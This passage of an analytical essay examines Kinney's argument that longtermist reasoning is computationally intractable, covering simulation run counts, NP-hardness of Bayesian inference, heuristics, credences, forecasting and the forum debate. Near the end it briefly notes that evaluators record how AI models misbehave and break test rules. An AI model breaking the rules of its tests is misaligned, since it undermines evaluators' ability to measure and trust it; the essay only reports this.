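| Within 50% of a probability of 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | over 100,000 years | 4 years |

Kinney's figure of 174 days is too high for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and far too low for a risk of 1 in a trillion. The runs are independent, so a thousand computers would finish them a thousand times faster. The modeller can also break a rare catastrophe into stages. If it requires four stages, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 given the ones before, estimating them separately takes about 12 million runs in total, or four days at Kinney's rate. This works only if the simulation can restart from each stage.

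Another problem is that nobody knows p beforehand. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, note that the required number of runs is finite only if the probability is above zero, and determining whether it is above zero is again the hard question. A forecaster can instead stop after a fixed number of runs and settle for an upper bound. If the catastrophe had a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more, the chance that a billion runs would all miss it is less than 1 in 20,000. That is more than enough for anyone whose threshold is 0.0001.

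### Comparing two options

To choose between two options, we only need to know which has the higher expected value. In the worst case, this is no easier than deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold. If one option has value 1 when V is true and 0 otherwise, and the other has value ε for certain, then the first is better exactly when P(V=1) > ε. An algorithm that always ranked two options correctly would therefore also solve the threshold problem.

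The number of runs depends on how close the options are. Let R be the distance between the best and worst possible payoffs, Δ the gap between the two expected values, and δ the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly. If we simulate both options and average the differences, about

2(R/Δ)² ln(1/δ)

pairs of runs are enough. With δ at 0.01, this is about 920 pairs if the gap is a tenth of the range, but about 9 × 10¹² if it is a millionth. The agent never has to calculate a probability. This is useful because, under standard assumptions, there are distributions that we can sample quickly but whose probabilities we can't compute quickly, as *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out.

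For longtermists, choosing wrongly may lose a great deal of value even when the gap between options is a tiny fraction of the range R, because the range is so large. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. That gap is R/10⁸, and detecting it would take about 9 × 10¹⁶ pairs of independent runs.

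Simulating both options with the same random draws can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. Suppose that a stockpile of vaccines turns the worst outcome into the best in one run per million and changes nothing in the others. The options' expected values then differ by only a millionth of the range between those outcomes, but 4.6 million pairs of runs give a 99% chance of seeing the stockpile make a difference at least once. Seeing this once is enough to show that the stockpile is better if we already know that it never does harm. If it prevented three catastrophes per million runs and caused two, we would need about 50 million pairs, still far fewer than 9 × 10¹².

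The saving depends on the two simulations staying the same except where the intervention matters. If any small change in the model alters who is born and what everyone does next, the paired runs soon have little in common and most of the saving disappears. A modeller can prevent this by leaving such effects out, but then has to justify the omission.

### Heuristics

In a paper published two years before Kinney's post, Thorstad and Mogensen give longtermists a reason to reject his assumption that a maxim must give a quick answer in every case. They ask how anyone can choose rationally if the value of most options depends mainly on long-term effects that nobody can foresee. They answer by separating the question of what to do from the question of how to decide what to do. An agent with no idea which option is best may still have a good procedure for choosing.

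Such procedures are often heuristics, simple rules that use only part of the available information. A person who recognises only one of two tennis players will do quite well by betting on that player. Heuristics save effort, and sometimes they are also more accurate than complicated methods. Thorstad and Mogensen explain this with a standard formula:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

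Adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last barely reduces the bias, but it makes the model more likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. That increases the variance and makes the predictions worse.

The right amount of modelling depends on the stakes. Someone deciding when to get up should ignore the distant future. Someone with $500 to give away should pass the decision to a larger organisation if possible, and otherwise use a rough model. Someone with a billion dollars should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term consequences.

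This deals well with everyday choices, but Kinney's argument is about the billion-dollar case, where Thorstad and Mogensen themselves recommend detailed models. Researchers also can't directly test a heuristic for the far future. They can compare the tennis rule's predictions with match results, but Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge that nobody has observed the long-term effects that these models are meant to predict.

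### Credences that nobody can check

An agent who can't finish the calculation still has to have some credence, or degree of belief, in the catastrophe. A commenter argued that if you are unsure whether something has zero probability, you shouldn't assign it zero. Kinney replied that we are not obliged to give an event positive probability just because we can't find out whether it has one, though he admitted he had no developed theory of how to reason under such limits. The commenter then proposed splitting credence equally between the two possibilities.

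Kinney objected that this differs from a case where we know nothing, because our other beliefs already imply an answer that we can't compute. Suppose we are 50% confident that the network implies a probability of 0 and 50% confident that it implies 0.02. Averaging the two gives us a credence of 0.01. If the network in fact implies 0, that credence contradicts our other beliefs.

That is true, but it seems acceptable. Someone who hasn't computed the 10³⁰th digit of pi can reasonably give a 10% credence to its being 7, even though arithmetic already determines whether it is. A different weakness of the commenter's proposal is that splitting credence equally between "zero" and "positive" does not settle how large the positive probability is. An agent needs to know that to weigh costs against benefits.

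Another exchange concerned logical induction, a method developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It requires less than perfect consistency. Roughly, no bettor using a fast strategy can make unlimited profits from the agent's credences while risking only a limited amount. Kinney admired this work but thought it left him free to choose any credence, including zero, when a contradiction would take too long to find, and he was nervous about using such credences to make decisions. A commenter replied that an agent with zero credence would accept a bet at any odds, and would lose a lot of money if it later changed its mind. Kinney also understates how much the method requires. Over a long series of similar questions with no pattern that it can detect, its credences come to match the frequency of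 true answers. This guarantee holds only in the long run, however, and does not determine today's credence in a single unprecedented event.

HaydenW asked which kind of probability Kinney meant. Objective chances are facts about the world, independent of anyone's beliefs, and many of them may be 0 or 1. They are a poor guide to action, because a coin that has already landed has a chance of 0 or 1 of being heads, but someone who hasn't looked should still bet as if it were one half. Credences are easier to find, since an agent only has to consider how confident they are, but checking whether all their credences fit together may be intractable. HaydenW suggested that a decision theory for agents with incoherent credences might solve this. The third kind, evidential probability, is the degree to which the agent's evidence supports a proposition. HaydenW thought it the most relevant kind for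 deciding what we ought to do, but added that philosophers already widely accept that people can't compute all of it.

Kinney's formal premises refer to agents' beliefs, which suggests credences, but he wants to compute what those beliefs imply. Another commenter asked whether longtermists could limit themselves to preventing harms they can compute to be possible, and linked this to a debate over how objective a justified belief must be. Kinney agreed that his approach was more "externalist" than much longtermist reasoning. On an externalist view, a belief's justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to. Someone who rejects that view can accept the theorem and still think agents should act on the best credences they can form.

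### Positive probabilities and fanaticism

A simpler proposal is to give every possible event a positive probability and concentrate on the more probable ones. Kinney replied that this is impossible if there is a continuum of events. For example, a bus equally likely to arrive at any moment between three and four o'clock has zero probability of arriving at exactly 3:30. A commenter answered that longtermists care about broad classes of events, such as extinction by 2100. Kinney pointed out that a broad class can have zero probability too. If we toss infinitely many fair coins, the probability that only finitely many land heads is zero. His mathematics is right, but his argument concerns finite belief networks, in which every combination of values can have a positive probability.

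He also said that good forecasters probably run something like a simulation in their heads. He said this works if every event has positive probability, but that assuming so begs the question against Don't Prevent Impossible Harms. The assumption doesn't beg the question, because that premise only concerns events with zero probability. If there are no such events, the premise is still true but never applies.

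Kinney's main worry is fanaticism. He accepts it as long as some events have zero probability, but fears that otherwise we will spend more and more on less and less likely catastrophes. One commenter saw no problem with preventing catastrophes as long as this does more good per dollar than the alternatives. Another thought that Kinney's real objection was to fanaticism, not computational complexity. Kinney answered that complexity makes the problem worse, because a tiny positive credence might contradict the agent's other beliefs without anyone being able to find out.

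The commenter seems to be right. Replacing zero with 10⁻³⁰ makes a practical difference only to someone who would act to avert a harm that unlikely. Someone who ignores very small probabilities can treat the two alike, though Thorstad and Mogensen note that nobody knows exactly where the threshold for ignoring them should be, or can reliably tell whether an astronomically small probability falls below it.

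In the comments, Kinney said he thought the best way out for longtermists was to assume that every event has positive probability, put limits on harms and costs, and hope that simulations give a small enough error. The figures above suggest that these simulations are computationally feasible for risks well above 1 in a million, if we can sample the network without much conditioning on effects.

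## Does the argument single out longtermism? The debate among effective altruists

Kinney ends *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* by advising effective altruists to go back to helping people who are in danger now. His model is the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 thought experiment, in which you see a child drowning in a shallow pool and should wade in, even if it ruins your new clothes. Singer concluded that rich people should do far more for the global poor, and Kinney thinks he was mostly right. Kinney adds that Singer's argument does not depend on our ability to predict anything, so his objections don't affect it.

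### The drowning child

Several commenters doubted that the argument singles out longtermism. One wrote that it "seems to prove too much", because it would also make it intractable to say whether a near-term project has any chance of achieving its aim. Another applied the argument to the thought experiment of saving a drowning child. The child may have descendants for thousands of years, this commenter argued, and nobody can compute what they will do. So if a moral theory tells us to promote the good whenever it occurs, it is NP-hard to say whether saving the child is better than not saving it.

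The mathematics supports the commenters. Cooper's proof builds a network from a formula. Suppose the child drowns if the network's final node Y is true and nobody steps in. A rescue lowers the probability of drowning from P(Y=1) to zero, so it helps exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An algorithm that could always determine whether a rescue helps could therefore determine whether any formula is satisfiable. The proof does not depend on when the accident happens.

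Near-term choices can be hard even when we know every outcome. Suppose a charity can fund any combination of 30 projects, and the value of each depends on which others go ahead. A clinic, for example, may be worth more if a road leads to it. There are 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, a little over a billion. Assessing them all at one per second would take 34 years, and each additional project would double the time. Other methods can often shorten the search, but no known method does so in every case.

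Moral theories that don't aim at the best outcome face similar problems. The commenter who discussed the drowning child mentioned rules that forbid any action with a non-zero probability of killing someone. Following such a rule requires finding out whether a probability is above zero, which is the problem Cooper proved hard. Duties can be hard to combine even without probabilities. If each duty offers three alternatives, such as "do A, do B or refrain from C", then deciding whether any course of action satisfies every duty is the satisfiability problem again. Someone who tries to learn good conduct from examples faces a similar difficulty, since finding the simplest rule that fits a set of examples is NP-hard for many kinds of rule.

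Kinney could accept all this and conclude that most moral theories sometimes fail to guide action. The commenter seemed open to that, and called the post a neat line of objection to moral theories. Another reader compared this objection to consequentialism as a whole with the old argument that central planners could never do the calculations needed to run an economy. But if the difficulty is this general, it gives effective altruists no reason to prefer Singer's programme to longtermism.

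A defender of the near term could say that the remote effects of a rescue cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, say this about everyday choices such as where to shop. The choice may well have enormous consequences centuries later, but we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so we can compare the options by their foreseeable effects. It is sensible to treat a rescue the same way, but nobody has derived the assumption that remote effects cancel out from a full network of their beliefs, and anyone who allows it can hardly forbid longtermists to simplify. Greaves and MacAskill think that spending on AI safety differs from shopping because it is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

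Another defence is to drop the aim of promoting the good overall. A duty to rescue the person in front of you requires forecasting only the next few minutes. This justifies saving the child in the pool, but effective altruists also have to choose between charities, and they do so by estimating how much good each will do.

### Unprecedented events

In reply, Kinney narrowed his target. He said we should be sceptical when someone gives a positive probability to an unprecedented event without a well-worked-out model of the process that would produce it. He thought this was more typical of long-term predictions. The commenter agreed about the scepticism but doubted that we can learn much from intractability about how sceptical to be of particular claims. Kinney answered that intractability gives us a good reason to demand a demonstrably tractable model before making massive sacrifices. Without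 one, he said, a person is only reporting that an unprecedented event follows from their beliefs, and people can't in general work out whether such an event does.

Most of this reply would hold even if P = NP. If a computer could do inference instantly on any network, someone would still have to choose the network, and for an unprecedented event we might have no good grounds for that choice.

Complexity partly explains why precedent matters. If thousands of people have fallen into pools, we can estimate the danger by counting how many drowned, without computing anything from a theory of water, lungs and bystanders. There are no past cases of human extinction, so any estimate has to come from reasoning, and Cooper's theorem gives us reason not to assume that the reasoner has worked out what their own beliefs imply. The same caution applies equally to a pundit predicting a coup next month in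 a country that has never had one. It no longer applies once the reasoner writes down a small network and computes the answer.

The reply also weakens Kinney's key assumption that a maxim must give a quick answer in every case. He accepts that we should act on climate models, although no algorithm can quickly handle every conceivable climate model. One commenter cited this as a sign that the assumption proves too much. The post's last paragraph makes the more modest claim that concern for future people fails to guide action "in some crucial cases".

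A commenter raised the same objection to *Everybody Wants to Rule the Future*, the LessWrong essay arguing that ranking longtermist projects is undecidable. The commenter observed that people nearly always have an incomplete view of the world, so the results seem to undermine almost any realistic appeal to expected value, and asked what would justify public decisions better. Blee-Goldman, who wrote the essay, did not know, but still thought that distributing malaria nets was a wonderful idea. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's own definitions. It treats an intervention as a first step (its example is distributing malaria nets) followed by the best plan available for the rest of time. Comparing nets with another project therefore belongs to the same undecidable class, unless we ignore everything after a certain date.

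In the comments, Blee-Goldman also used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe. According to the theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to all software, including the kind that runs pacemakers, yet engineers can prove that particular programs behave correctly. Rice's theorem does not show that AI systems are harder to verify than pacemaker software, though they may be much harder.

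### What longtermists defend

The commenter who raised the drowning child also thought most longtermists would reject Prevent Possible Harms. The principle covers events we can do nothing about, so it may conflict with "ought implies can", which Kinney uses to support his other moral premise. It also requires sacrifices regardless of how much they would reduce the danger. The commenter overstated the principle by reading it as requiring any sacrifice, however large, but was right that it ignores effectiveness.

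Greaves and MacAskill defend a different claim, "axiological strong longtermism", about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money or which career a person should choose. In those decisions, they argue, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts at some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now. They rank options by their value given the information available at the time of the choice. They don't say that we must prevent every possible catastrophe, and the commenter noted that their view is compatible with absolute rules against doing terrible things.

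Greaves and MacAskill estimate that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, ignoring the nets' effects on later centuries. At that rate, a billion dollars saves 250,000 lives. In one of their scenarios, humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, which gives 10¹⁴ future people. A billion dollars spent on preventing extinction would then do more good than nets if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 2.5 in a billion. A longtermist has to estimate whether spending would achieve this for only one good project, because the argument needs only a lower bound on the good that the best project would do.

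A very small probability therefore replaces the universal question that makes Kinney's problem NP-hard. If the simulations share no random draws, detecting a difference of 2.5 in a billion would take about 10¹⁸ pairs of runs.

It is harder to say where the probabilities should come from. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is little objective guidance, and they have some sympathy with the objection that their numbers are arbitrary. They answer that the numbers would have to be implausibly low to reverse the conclusion. Suppose there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and a billion dollars reduces that chance by 0.001% of its value. Then spending on AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than spending the same amount on bed nets. They consider this combination unreasonable, but admit that others dispute it.

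Kinney would presumably ask which model makes it unreasonable. That is a good question for Greaves and MacAskill, but it doesn't depend on the complexity of inference, because multiplying three numbers is easy and the dispute is about whether anyone can justify the numbers.

### Models or forecasts

Kinney wants effective altruists to spend less on forecasting and more on modelling. He uses "forecasting" to mean surveys of experts and sites such as Metaculus, which combine many people's predictions. He says effective altruists should investigate a possible catastrophe by modelling the system that might produce it, comparing the model with data, and refining it until it gives reliable estimates.

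A commenter asked Kinney about forecasters who answer open-ended questions and have demonstrably good track records. Another linked to an analysis of futurists' longer-term predictions. Good track records are a strong point against the theoretical argument. If events that a forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, the forecasts are useful, even if nobody knows how the forecaster makes them and it has been proved that no method works for every network.

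Kinney had not fully made up his mind about the futurists, but he noted that they had a different task. They said what they thought would happen, and did not assign probabilities to a variable based on known parameters. He also didn't see how a statement by Isaac Asimov that something will happen could tell anyone what to do about it. The commenter agreed that the tasks differ, but thought the difference was too small to stop longtermism from guiding action. The commenter also thought that examples of people who set out to affect the world 10 or 20 years ahead and succeeded would mostly refute Kinney, and that finding them seemed trivial. Such examples show that planning over decades is possible, but not that anyone can do it for extinction or over the centuries that interest Greaves and MacAskill.

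The commenter also compared AI risk to an election. An election night could go in infinitely many ways, down to the exact spot where a candidate is standing at 10 p.m., but we still give each candidate a positive probability of winning. The commenter thought we should treat human extinction through AI by 2100 the same way. Kinney answered that a broad class of events can have zero probability. He added that we understand how elections work, since we can estimate turnout and how the votes will divide, then add them up to see who wins. He thought we had nothing like this understanding of artificial general intelligence.

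The commenter called this the crux. They argued that we understand AI much less well, but well enough to assign positive and probably substantial probabilities, and that when a detailed model is impractical we have to use the evidence we have. They added that people often trust explicit models too much, even though economic models can be oversimplified and climate models may miss extreme outcomes.

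Both of them have a point, but track records are less useful for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes than forecasts of elections. Suppose two forecasters each give a set of events a 1 in 1,000 chance, but the first forecaster's events happen once in 1,000 times and the second's happen once in 100. Over 500 such questions, we would expect an average of 0.5 events for the first and five for the second, so we would need hundreds of resolved questions to tell the forecasters apart with any confidence. We can't get that evidence from questions about extinction, because nobody would be left to record the result.

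One forecast in the survey that Kinney criticised can now be checked. In 2016 more than 300 machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 10% chance that by 2025 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI did not reach that point by 2025, but this favours a more sceptical forecast only slightly. Someone who had said 1% would have given a 99% chance that AI would fall short, compared with the researchers' 90%, which is a ratio of 1.1. The researchers also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach that point by 2061, which cannot be checked yet.

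Funders did not follow Kinney's advice. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts of threats to humanity. That December, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. It later gave the institute a $75,000 prize for the write-up of the tournament. Kinney worries that forecasts lend false authority to speculative dangers, but Open Philanthropy valued the tournament's results because it considered them the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

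### Climate change and AI

Kinney's example of good practice is climate science. Its models can't make detailed predictions a century ahead, but they all give extremely harmful warming a positive probability. He adds that fighting climate change is not especially longtermist, since it is already doing damage. The commenter who used the drowning child example replied that this is no objection to longtermism. If work on the climate is the best thing we can do for the far future, then longtermism implies that we should do it, and some self-described longtermists are working on the wrong problem.

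The contrast with AI is also less sharp than Kinney suggests, because climate models support the claim that warming is "extremely harmful" much better than the claim that it is fatal to civilisation. To connect severe warming to a permanent collapse, a longtermist would have to model wars, famines and governments, where the evidence is much weaker.

Kinney wrote in 2022 that nobody knew whether a superintelligence able to threaten humanity was physically possible. He responded to the suggestion that we could scan a brilliant person's brain and run the copy faster by warning that physics may not allow what we can conceive. Speeding up a brain might be like accelerating something past the speed of light, or it might be possible. He also noted a difficulty for his own argument, which assumes that human thought has the same limits as a computer. That assumption is less plausible if no computer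 could ever emulate a brain. He suggested that brains might compute at a level smaller than the neuron, which a scan would miss, or that physics might limit how fast an emulation could run.

By December 2026, very capable AI was no longer just a thought experiment. AI models were producing new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and developers and outside evaluators were measuring what the models could do and recording how they misbehaved in tests. Modellers therefore have some real frequencies to use, such as how often a model breaks the rules of a given test, but they still have no data-backed way to get from those to a probability of extinction. The models that might cause a catastrophe may behave differently from the ones already tested, and nobody has seen how people and institutions would respond to a failure on that scale.

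### Reception

Kinney's post was an entry in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism. In *Announcing a contest*, the organisers offered $100,000 in prizes and set a deadline of 1 September 2022. They eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 submissions, but Kinney's did not win a prize. The judge who doubted its use of worst cases compared the argument to the physicist David Deutsch's views on AI. Kinney said he was touched to be among the top posts the judge disagreed with, but he could not see the connection because the piece the judge had linked to did not discuss complexity classes.

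Readers on the forum were often enthusiastic about the mathematics but unconvinced by the conclusion. One called the post brilliant and added eight numbered questions and a list of corrections. Another thought the theoretical arguments seemed right but wasn't sure "how much they bite in practice". The harshest commenter said that at most two paragraphs of the post addressed whether longtermist reasoning can guide action.

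Some of the exchanges ended close to agreement. The commenter who first said that the argument proves too much agreed with Kinney that a bare number for the risk from AI should not change anyone's mind much, and that we should ask for the reasons behind it. The commenter still wanted to use their own credence in decisions, while being careful about where it came from, and Kinney was happy to leave the matter there. Kinney also agreed with a reader who suggested making society more resilient instead of trying to predict specific disasters. Stored food, for example, would help after a volcanic eruption, a crop disease or a nuclear war, though deciding how much to store would still require a rough idea of how likely such disasters are.

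That November, Kinney spoke at the Global Priorities Institute, which had published Greaves and MacAskill's paper the year before. The title of his talk named consequentialism, which suggests a broader target than longtermism.
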